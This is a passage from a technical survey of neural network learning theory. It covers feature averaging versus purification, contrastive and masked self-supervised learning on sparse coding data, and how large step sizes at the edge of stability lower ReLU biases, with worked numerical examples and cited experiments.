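*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) challenges the account's earlier claim that clean training produces neurons dominated by one atom. Each input is x = Mⱼ + ξ, where Mⱼ is one of d orthogonal atoms of length √n and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Some atoms belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The paper proves that every positive neuron converges to roughly the sum of all positive atoms, and every negative neuron to roughly the sum of all negative atoms.

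Such a network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but a perturbation of length about √(n/d) is enough to make it misclassify. A network with one neuron per atom would withstand perturbations of order √n. With 100 atoms, averaging therefore makes the perturbation needed about ten times smaller, up to constants. The attack direction is again −yMw*, which subtracts the atoms of the correct class and adds those of the other.

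The thresholds probably account for much of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result. In the averaging theorem, the biases stay close to zero, so a positive neuron can respond to every positive atom and learn a mixture of them all. In *Feature Purification*, the rising threshold stops the losing atoms from activating a neuron by themselves. The hand-set schedule for raising the threshold simplifies the proof and also helps determine whether neurons separate the atoms.

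More detailed labels can also separate the atoms. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the network to name the atom instead of the class, each neuron aligned with a single atom, and the resulting two-class predictions had the best possible robustness up to a constant. Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness, because another network has almost no loss on the same task but remains fragile. The result also depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

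The theorem requires n to be at least of order d^10, but the effect appeared in simulations with 10 atoms in 3,072 dimensions. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, one ResNet-18 was trained on the original ten classes and another on the same classes merged into two groups of five. When both were used to predict the group, the network trained on ten classes was more robust as the perturbations grew, and the same was true on MNIST. In the purification account, robustness comes from training on attacks, but neither network was trained on any.

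## Contrastive and other self-supervised learning

The networks in the last two sections learned from labels, whereas self-supervised learning trains a network on a task that needs none, such as recognising that two altered copies came from the same photograph. Researchers then freeze the hidden weights and train a linear readout on a smaller labelled dataset. The first stage provides no information about which parts of an input will matter later, so the network could learn to represent the noise instead of the atoms. Theorists have used sparse coding data to work out when this happens and how to prevent it.

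### Positive pairs and negative examples

Contrastive learning alters one input in two ways, for instance by cropping a photograph in two places and changing the colours. The two altered copies, or views, x⁺ and x⁺⁺ form a positive pair, and other inputs x₁, …, x_N serve as negative examples. Researchers call the alterations augmentations. The network turns each input x into a representation f(x), the vector of its m neuron outputs, and training minimises

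−τ log[exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ))],

where s = ⟨f(x⁺), f(x⁺⁺)⟩ and sᵢ = ⟨f(x⁺), f(xᵢ)⟩. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. This is the usual classification loss for the task of picking the other view of x⁺ out of N + 1 candidates. With τ = 1 and three negative examples of similarity 0, the loss is 1.39 if s = 0 and 0.34 if s = 2.

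### Why identical views favour the noise

Wen and Li analyse this loss for a layer of paired threshold neurons, on data where the noise vector is much longer than the signal vector. In the earlier example with d = 10,000 atoms and n = 100 million input dimensions, the signal has length 1.5 and the noise has length 170.

Without augmentation, both views are the same input with the same noise. To lower the loss, the network must give each input a long representation that is nearly orthogonal to the others. It can do this better by representing the noise than by representing the atoms, because many inputs share atoms. In the example, the inner product of a noise vector with itself is about 30,000, while its inner product with another input's noise is about 3.

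Wen and Li prove that f(x) then points in almost the same direction as f(ξ), the representation of the noise alone. If the later task is to predict ⟨w*, z⟩ with a linear readout, the average squared error stays above a constant, however many labelled examples are available. (For classification, the paper states that accuracy tends to zero. This can't be literally true of the best readout, since reversing its predictions would make them almost perfect.)

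The proof tracks how fast the weights grow in each direction. The thresholds start at zero, so a paired neuron outputs ⟨w, x⟩. Early in training, the negative examples roughly cancel out, and each step adds a multiple of the average of ⟨w, x⁺⁺⟩x⁺ to the weights. If both views equal x, the component of w along any direction grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the average squared component of x in that direction. That average is σ² for a direction that contains only noise, where σ is the noise's standard deviation per coordinate, and σ² plus the average of zⱼ² for the direction of atom j.

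Atoms therefore grow somewhat faster, but they start with only a ten-thousandth of each neuron's squared length. Wen and Li treat the difference in rates as negligible for large d, but it shrinks very slowly. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, an atom grows 1.7 times as fast as a noise direction for d = 10,000 and 1.4 times as fast for d = 10¹⁰⁰. At practical sizes the atoms might catch up, unless the noise were stronger than in this version of the model. Wen and Li say that their theory holds for a wider range of settings.

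### Hiding half of the coordinates

Their remedy is an augmentation called RandomMask. It assigns each input coordinate to one of the two views at random, sets it to zero in the other view, and doubles what remains. If D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, then

x⁺ = 2Dx and x⁺⁺ = 2(I − D)x.

Take the four-dimensional input from the opening section, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7), which is the atom M₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) plus the noise (0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2). If the first view gets coordinates 1 and 3, the views are

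x⁺ = (1.2, 0, 1.2, 0) and x⁺⁺ = (0, 0.6, 0, 1.4).

Their inner products with M₁ are 1.2 and 1.0. The atom contributes 1 to each, while the noise contributes 0.2 to the first and 0 to the second. These two noise terms come from different coordinates, so if the noise is independent across coordinates, as Wen and Li assume, neither term carries information about the other.

The atom appears in both views because it is spread over many coordinates. An atom concentrated on one coordinate, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), would contribute 2 to one view and nothing to the other. Wen and Li therefore assume that no entry of an atom is much larger than 1/√n. The dimension n must also be large for masked atoms to remain distinguishable. In the example, x⁺ has the same inner product with M₃ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) as with M₁, because the two atoms agree on coordinates 1 and 3. In n dimensions, a random mask creates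 an overlap between two atoms of only order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The masks change the growth rates. The average of ⟨w, x⁺⁺⟩x⁺ no longer contains a noise term, because no coordinate appears in both views. For d = 10,000, again with constants of 1, the rates are as follows.

| Direction | Identical views | Masked views |
|---|---|---|
| An atom | 0.00053 | 0.00022 |
| Noise only | 0.00030 | About 0 |

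An augmentation should make the unwanted parts of the two views independent while keeping the wanted parts correlated, so that the network can match the views only by using the wanted parts. Wen and Li call this principle feature decoupling.

### What the network then learns

After this first stage, the neurons' weights consist mostly of atoms. Wen and Li then raise the thresholds, and neurons that happened to start closer to one atom specialise in it, much as in the supervised case. With d^1.01 neurons, or about 11,000 in the example, each neuron ends up with at most a constant number of large atom components, and every atom is the only large component of some neurons. The remaining components make up a vanishing share of each neuron's squared length, but this bound still allows a dense mixture like the one that makes supervised networks fragile.

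The learned representation of x is close to that of Mz, so the network has removed nearly all the noise. A linear readout can then predict ⟨w*, z⟩ with vanishing error, or its sign with accuracy approaching 100%. This takes about d^1.001 labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is little more than one per atom. Wen and Li estimate that linear regression on the raw inputs could need as many as d^100 examples.

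The theorem depends on a threshold schedule that Wen and Li set by hand. They keep every threshold at zero during the first stage, then reset it in proportion to the length of the neuron's weight vector and increase it at every step until it reaches a fixed limit. In their simulations, learned thresholds rose with augmentation and fell without it, but they do not prove this.

### Cropping and colour distortion

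Wen and Li trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and visualized what the neurons responded to. They also plotted the representations from a Wide-ResNet using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

Without augmentation, the weights changed from their random starting values, but the learned features looked meaningless. With cropping alone, the network learned some recognisable features along with dense mixtures of colour, and the representations did not form well-separated clusters. Adding colour distortion removed some of the colour mixtures, sharpened the edges and shapes, and produced clearer clusters, consistent with the sparser firing described earlier. This evidence is mostly visual, and the paper does not measure how closely any neuron matches an atom.

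The need for colour distortion also shows where RandomMask differs from real augmentations. Wen and Li present the mask as an analogue of cropping, and it is enough on their data because the noise in each coordinate is independent. The overall colour of a photograph affects nearly all its pixels, so it would survive in both views under cropping or RandomMask. Two crops can also overlap and share pixel noise. The experiments therefore support the general principle of decoupling better than they support the particular noise model. Whether a feature is unwanted also depends on the later task. The supervised networks, which Wen and Li trained without colour distortion, had far more colour features, presumably because colour helps to identify some objects.

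### Predicting what is hidden

Masking can also help when the model is trained to fill in the missing coordinates, as BERT is. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of masking for dictionary learning, where the learner does not know d and may choose a dictionary with too many atoms.

They prove that ordinary reconstruction can then favour the wrong dictionary, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A learner with spare atoms can use each one to represent a combination of two true atoms. A code with k active entries can then combine up to 2k true atoms, and this extra freedom lets it fit the noise. The construction needs a dictionary with at least on the order of d²n atoms, but it works at any signal strength.

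Their alternative finds the code from the visible coordinates, using orthogonal matching pursuit, and measures the error only on the hidden ones. Fitting the noise in the visible coordinates no longer reduces the error, because the noise in the hidden ones is independent of it. As the signal becomes stronger, the loss of the true dictionary approaches the lowest possible, but this does not rule out other dictionaries that do equally well.

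The simulations used n = 100, d = 200, k = 5 and noise with about the same norm as the signal. Masked training hid a tenth of the coordinates at a time, and the learned atoms were initialized from sample inputs. Ordinary reconstruction moved the dictionary further from the true atoms whenever it had more than 200 atoms. Masked training brought it closer at every size except 1,000, where the dictionary had one atom for every training example. With very little noise, the two methods performed almost identically. The learner was a sparse coding algorithm, so these experiments compare the losses but don't test whether a neural network would find the atoms.

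### Learning without negative examples

Negative examples train a network to tell inputs apart. Without them, it could match every positive pair perfectly by giving all inputs the same representation, which researchers call complete collapse. Normalising each neuron's output to a fixed variance prevents this, but the network can still undergo dimensional collapse, in which the neurons all compute the same thing, up to sign.

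Learning without negative examples can fail even when the representation does not collapse. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) studies sparse coding data with random masking and no dense noise. For a one-layer ReLU network, the loss without negative examples has infinitely many global minima that are not collapsed but are far from the true solution, whereas every global minimum of the contrastive loss recovers the true features, up to their order.

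Yet methods without negative examples work well in practice. Bootstrap Your Own Latent, introduced by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues in 2020, achieved state-of-the-art results on images using a prediction head, a small trainable layer applied to the representation of only one view. The head could learn to copy its input, in which case collapse would still minimise the loss. Wen and Li (2022) explain why training can nevertheless avoid collapse in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*.

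Their data are simpler than the sparse coding model. Each image consists of patches and contains only one of two features, a strong one v₁ or a weak one v₂. The feature appears without noise in several patches, with the same sign and strength in each, and the other patches contain only noise orthogonal to both features. The neurons cube their inner products instead of applying a threshold. The augmentation gives each view a random half of the patches, so the noise in the two views is independent.

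Without a head, the push towards a feature is roughly proportional to the sixth power of its strength. If v₁ is twice as strong as v₂, a neuron that starts equally aligned with both gets a push towards v₁ that is 64 times as large as its push towards v₂. Wen and Li prove that every neuron then learns only v₁, provided that the number of neurons is much smaller than the ratio of the two strengths. This collapsed solution is a global minimum, so learning v₂ as well would not lower the loss.

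They analyse the head for a network with two neurons. If f₁ and f₂ are the neurons' outputs, the head turns the second output into

F₂ = f₂ + E f₁,

where E is a trainable number that starts at zero. The neuron with the luckier start, say the first, learns v₁ before the other has learned much. The quickest way to make the second output match across the two views is then to change E, which borrows the first neuron's response to v₁. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect.

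The second neuron then learns v₂ faster than v₁, an acceleration effect. Suppose that, after borrowing, F₂ has size 1 on images with the strong feature and 0.1 on images with the weak one. Normalisation removes the overall scale, leaving a ratio of 10 to 1. Adding 0.1 to the first size by learning v₁ changes the ratio to 11 to 1, while adding 0.1 to the second by learning v₂ changes it to 5 to 1. Learning v₂ therefore changes the normalised output much more.

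Training also treats the other view's output as a fixed target, an operation called stop-gradient. The target has no head, so it contains little of the borrowed v₁ and does not push the second neuron towards it. In this model, the second neuron learns the weak feature only if training uses both normalisation and stop-gradient. The neurons then end up detecting different features, and E returns to nearly zero.

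Wen and Li tested a similar head in a ResNet-18 on three image datasets. The head was a matrix that started as the identity, and training changed only its off-diagonal entries, which play the role of E. It worked about as well as the usual two-layer head, but much worse when kept fixed at the identity. The off-diagonal entries rose and then fell in all three datasets, but returned to zero in only some experiments. This agrees with the predicted sequence, but doesn't show that the neurons were borrowing strong features. The proof also requires the head to learn more slowly than the neurons.

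### Rare atoms

Rare atoms, like weak ones, can be hard to learn. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the contrastive theory to atoms of unequal frequency. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a sparse combination of atoms plus noise. The tokens pass through an attention layer, which mixes information between positions, and then through threshold neurons. The theory assumes that the two members of a positive pair contain the same atoms but independent noise, so it needs no mask.

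An atom's final weight, like its early growth rate, scales with its frequency. If the most common atom is r times as frequent as the rarest, the theorem guarantees on the order of m/d^(r²) neurons that specialise in each atom. For r = 2, guaranteeing even one such neuron takes about d⁴ neurons, compared with about d when all atoms are equally common. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the number of specialised neurons, so it does not prove that smaller networks fail.

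Liao and colleagues also analyse a form of pruning as a remedy. Each training step leaves out the neurons with the smallest weights when computing the loss, then updates all neurons. Neurons with small weights tend to detect rare atoms, so leaving them out raises the loss on inputs that contain rare atoms and gives those inputs more influence on the update.

They tested pruning on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth, in percentage points.

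| Dataset | Accuracy, no pruning | Accuracy, pruning | Gap, no pruning | Gap, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The CIFAR-100 results fit the explanation well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by seven points but the gap hardly changed, so pruning must have helped common classes about as much as rare ones.

### Images and captions

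A caption can serve as the second view of an image. *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models an image as x = Mz + ξ and its caption as y = Hz′ + ξ′, each with its own dictionary and network. In a good pair, z and z′ are the same. The noise in the caption is unrelated to the noise in the image, so the pair is decoupled without masking.

Web captions bring a different problem because they can mention things the image does not show, such as the price of an advertised car. In the model, a poor caption sometimes omits an atom present in the image, and sometimes includes an unrelated atom that tends to accompany that atom. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on such image-caption pairs learns neurons that mix the two atoms in comparable amounts. Augmentation could not separate them, because the false association is part of the sparse signal.

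The remedy is to train a caption generator on a smaller set of good pairs, write new captions for the other images, and keep the old or new caption, whichever matches the image better. In the model, this reduces the probability of a false association from a constant to order 1/d, and each neuron then learns a single atom. The network can also classify images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, while a network trained on the original captions misclassifies a constant fraction of them.

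For evidence from real models, Sun and colleagues compared CLIP, a widely used image-text model, with LaCLIP, which is trained with some captions rewritten by a language model. LaCLIP was more accurate in 16 of 18 comparisons across three training datasets and six tests. Rewriting makes captions more varied as well as more accurate, so these results do not show that false associations caused CLIP's lower accuracy.

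A more controlled experiment randomly shuffled a share of the captions and retrained CLIP's last layer. As the share grew, the neurons' weight vectors became more similar to one another and accuracy fell. In a separate test on the original CLIP, keeping only the neurons least similar to the rest gave better accuracy than keeping a random selection. Sun and colleagues use low similarity as a sign that a neuron represents a single feature, but this evidence is indirect, because two neurons that each mix several atoms will also be at right angles if they share no atoms.

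## How a network learns its thresholds

A hidden layer needs negative biases to respond sparsely to noisy, sparsely coded data. Allen-Zhu and Li choose a schedule for those biases, as do Wen and Li, so their theorems don't explain how training would find the biases. Shi and colleagues let gradient descent update the biases, but their data contain no noise for a threshold to remove. Karp and colleagues prove that a bias can fall without a schedule in a convolutional network whose output weights stay at +1 and −1.

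Ahn and colleagues studied a network whose output weights are also trained. In their experiments, the bias became clearly negative only when the training steps were large enough that the loss jumped up and down instead of falling smoothly. They argue that these jumps lower the bias.

### A network with three parameters

The data follow the one-atom model described earlier, x = λyMⱼ + ξ with label y, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. Ahn and colleagues first assume that the network knows the atoms, which can then be the coordinate axes. The network has two neurons for each of the d coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values:

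f(x) = a⁺ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b).

Training adjusts only a⁺, a⁻ and b. A good solution has a positive a⁺, a negative a⁻ and a negative b. The main experiment used d = 200 and λ = 3. With these values, a network with b = 0 and equal and opposite output weights just adds up the coordinates and gets the label right about 58% of the time. A bias of −2 would raise this to about 73%.

Ahn and colleagues trained the network on 300 examples, starting from b = 0 and small random output weights. They kept the step size times the number of steps at 10, so that runs with larger steps did not also train further. A run with a step size of 0.000025 therefore took 400,000 steps, and one with a step size of 0.0025 took 4,000. The bias hardly moved at step sizes of 0.000025 and 0.00025. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss rose and fell and the sum a⁺ + a⁻ swung widely. Test accuracy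 also increased with the step size.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The largest learning rate at which gradient descent is stable depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the loss is ½Sw² for a single weight w. Its slope is Sw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηS)w. If S = 10, a learning rate of 0.15 multiplies w by −0.5 at each step, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. A learning rate of 0.21 multiplies w by −1.1, so each jump is larger than the last. Training is stable only if S is below 2/η.

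With many weights, the relevant number is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Here, sharpness means this eigenvalue rather than the trace used in the work on flat minima described earlier. Many convergence proofs assume steps small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) notes that the small steps and special starting points in these proofs are known to limit feature learning.

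In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when real networks train with a constant step size, the sharpness often rises early in training to near this limit, 2/η, and stays there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. This behaviour is called the edge of stability. Ahn and colleagues saw it in their three-parameter network during the early phase, when the bias was falling fastest.

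### A network with one neuron

To understand what happens at the edge, Ahn and colleagues reduced the problem to a linear network with one neuron. Its output is xy, where x is the input weight and y is the output weight. (In this subsection, x and y are weights, not an input and its label.) The input is always 1 and the label is +1 or −1 at random, so the best output is zero. The loss is ℓ(xy), where ℓ is convex and symmetric around zero, and its slope is never steeper than 1.

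Every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a minimum with the same loss, but these minima differ in sharpness. If ℓ has curvature 1 at zero, the sharpness at the minimum (0, y) is y², so the minimum is flatter when y is closer to zero.

With very small steps, the weights follow the gradient flow

dx/dt = −ℓ′(xy) y and dy/dt = −ℓ′(xy) x.

The rate of change of y² − x² is then −2xyℓ′(xy) + 2xyℓ′(xy) = 0, so y² − x² stays constant. If the starting values x₀ and y₀ satisfy y₀ > x₀ > 0, the flow ends at x = 0 with y² = y₀² − x₀².

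Gradient descent with a larger step η follows roughly the same path until x is close to zero. There ℓ′(xy) is about xy, and the updates become

x ← (1 − ηy²)x and y ← (1 − ηx²)y.

If y² is below 2/η, x shrinks toward zero and training ends near the gradient-flow solution. If y² is above 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. This growth is limited because ℓ is less curved farther from zero. y shrinks at each step, whether x is positive or negative, and x keeps changing sign until y² falls below 2/η.

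Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with ℓ(s) = √(1 + s²) and η = 0.25, so 2/η = 8. Starting from x = 3 and y = 4, y² − x² is 7, and x soon settles at zero. Starting from x = 3 and y = 6, y² − x² is 27, and the first steps are as follows.

| Step | x | y | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 5.25 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4.88 | 23.8 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 4.84 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.69 | 22.0 |
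| 5 | −0.58 | 4.57 | 20.9 |

From here x keeps changing sign until y² is slightly below 8. For this loss and a rescaled logistic loss, Ahn and colleagues prove that the final sharpness lies between 2/η − Cη and 2/η for some constant C, unless x lands exactly on zero along the way. Gradient flow from the same start would end at a sharpness of 27. Reaching the flatter solution takes longer, because x oscillates for on the order of log(1/η)/η² steps, while training without oscillation takes on the order of 1/η steps.

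### Why the bias falls

Early in training, the three-parameter network behaves much like the single neuron. With the bias near zero, about half of its neurons respond to noise, and each of the two sums in f(x) is close to d g(b), where g(b) is the average of ReLU(u + b) for a standard Gaussian u. g(b) equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, at b = 0 and falls towards zero as b becomes more negative. For d = 200, noise contributes about 80 to each sum, while an atom of strength 3 adds only about 2.6 to one of them. The output is therefore about A g(b) for every input, where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻).

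The two labels are equally common, so the best constant output is zero. The network can reach it by bringing A to zero or by lowering b. Ahn and colleagues describe this phase with what they call the mean model:

A ← A − 2d²η ℓ′(A g(b)) g(b)

b ← b − η ℓ′(A g(b)) A g′(b).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss averaged over the two labels. A corresponds to x in the one-neuron network, and g(b) corresponds to y.

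The updates to A contain the factor 2d², which is 80,000 for d = 200, so with small steps A reaches zero before b has moved much. Because a quantity like y² − x² is conserved, the final bias is about −0.3A₀²/d², where A₀ is the starting value of A. For A₀ = 1 and d = 200, that is about −0.000008. Once A is zero, b stops changing in the mean model.

With larger steps, A overshoots. The curvature of ℓ at zero is ¼, so when A is small its update is approximately

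A ← (1 − ½ηd²g(b)²)A.

A bounces if the sharpness at A = 0, which is ½d²g(b)², exceeds 2/η. Each bounce lowers the bias b, because ℓ′(A g(b)) always has the same sign as A. Lowering b reduces g(b), and therefore the sharpness, until A can settle.

The bias falls because the network's response to noise makes training unstable. The atoms do not contribute to this fall, and any benefit for detecting them comes afterwards.

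### The critical step size

At b = 0 the sharpness is d²/(4π). Setting this equal to 2/η gives a critical step size of

η = 8π/d².

For d = 200, the predicted critical step size is 25.13/40,000, or about 0.00063. Ahn and colleagues looked closely at step sizes around 0.0006 and found a sharp transition in the real network, close to the prediction. Whether a step is large depends on the sharpness, and for d = 10,000 the critical size would be about 0.00000025.

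Their theorem covers the mean model on both sides of the transition. If the step is smaller than the critical size by a fixed proportion, the final bias is only of order 1/d². If the step is larger, and A is never exactly zero while bouncing, the bias ends low enough that g(b) ≤ 2/√(ηd²). This guarantees only that the bias falls far enough to restore stability. The table shows the guaranteed bias for d = 200, the share of neurons that noise alone would activate at that bias, and the accuracy that equal and opposite output weights would give for λ = 3.

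| Step size | Multiple of critical size | Bias at most | Active on noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00079 | 1.25 | −0.087 | 47% | 59% |
| 0.0025 | 4 | −0.49 | 31% | 61% |
| 0.014 | 23 | −1 | 16% | 64% |
| 1.4 | 2,200 | −2 | 2% | 73% |

The bias starts to move at the transition but becomes useful only at much larger steps. The guarantee may understate the effect, because the bias can fall further than the bound requires, and in the real network it can keep changing after the mean model stops being accurate.

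### Unknown atoms and a deep network

Ahn and colleagues also trained a network that had to learn the atoms. Each of its 2,000 neurons had its own weight vector and output weight, but all shared one bias. The network learned from 20,000 examples, with d = 100 and λ = 5. The bias again fell more with a large step, and the average output weight oscillated. This agrees with the mean model, although the theorem doesn't cover such a network.

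Ahn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-10, computing each step from the whole training set. With large steps, the loss was uneven, the network's average output oscillated, and the median bias in the last convolutional layer fell steadily. Stochastic gradient descent on all ten classes gave similar results with batches of 100 and 1,000 images. The average activation in that layer also fell, which they take as a sign of a sparser representation.

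A lower median bias could mean that neurons have become selective, or that some of them have stopped responding to anything. *Architectural Optimization and Feature Learning for High-Dimensional Time Series Datasets* (2022) found that large steps left many second-layer units at zero on the entire training set, without hurting performance. In some runs only one unit remained in use. Counting how many of the ResNet's units respond to at least some images would distinguish the two possibilities.

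Trainable biases also don't always change much. In *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023), a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits started with all its biases at the same value. During training, the share of active neurons changed by at most 2.5% when that value was 0 or −0.5, and by at most 10% when it was −1. The sparsity of the layers depended much more on the starting value than on training.

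### Limits of the explanation

The theorem covers only the mean model, which approximates the network. The mean model gives a⁺ and a⁻ identical updates, so it cannot make one positive and the other negative, which the task requires. It describes how the bias falls but not how the network learns the labels. It also assumes that the atoms are known and that every training step uses the full dataset. Ahn and colleagues leave open how a two-layer network solves the whole problem, including finding the atoms. They cite later work by Minhak Song and Chulhee Yun that extends their analysis to more complex models.

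This mechanism doesn't explain how networks could learn the thresholds that some theorems set by hand. Allen-Zhu and Li, and also Wen and Li, use paired neurons with opposite output signs, whose responses to noise cancel on average. The sum of the paired output weights, A in Ahn's notation, is always zero, so it can't oscillate. A is also always zero in Karp's network, yet the bias still falls. Large steps may therefore be necessary in Ahn's network, at least within the training time used there, but not for learning thresholds in general. One could test this by forcing a⁻ = −a⁺ in the three-parameter network and training it with the same large steps. If the bias still fell, the oscillation of A could not be the only cause.

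Large steps can also produce sparse features in networks that have no biases, and so no thresholds to learn. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of this kind to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. The weight vectors stayed near their random starting points when the steps were small, but clustered along the teacher's few directions when the steps were large. The clustering made the network simpler, since many neurons then shared a direction.

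### Later work on large steps

Later research supports the broad claim that large steps change what a network learns, but it has not yet confirmed that oscillating output weights lower the biases. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) cites threshold neurons as one reason large steps favour sparse solutions, but it studies how the initial step size affects which features a network learns.

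Two papers from 2026 are mainly about the speed of training. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* that gradient descent converges at the edge of stability for a network of two ReLU neurons with one input. They also give a schedule of increasing step sizes that reduces the loss at a rate of 1/(T log T) after T steps, faster than the usual 1/T. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) proves a rate of 1/T² for linear models and two-layer networks. These results help explain how large steps reduce the loss, but not which features the network learns.

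*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) is more relevant to biases. With a single input, a ReLU neuron's weight and bias together determine where the network's output bends. In the paper's experiments, larger step sizes gave simpler functions, whose slope changed less in total. This fits the idea that flat solutions restrict what neurons can do, but it doesn't show that the restriction works by making biases more negative.

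The nearest theoretical parallel is *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023), which considers data with strong and weak features. With small learning rates, the network fits the training data smoothly but fails to learn the weak features, so it does badly on new examples that lack strong ones. Large learning rates make training oscillate, and the oscillation causes the network to learn the weak features. Here too, the network learns something through instability that it misses in smooth training, but it learns a direction in the input rather than a threshold.

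*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports sparser activations with large steps across a range of datasets, networks and optimisers, but gives a different explanation. Barsbey and colleagues studied images with a misleading shortcut, such as digits whose colour indicates the right answer in all but 2.5% of the training examples. Networks trained with large steps relied more on the digit's shape. They stress the role of confident mistakes on the few exceptions. Such mistakes produce large gradients that push the network away from the shortcut. A network could become sparse in this way or through falling biases, so measuring sparsity alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.
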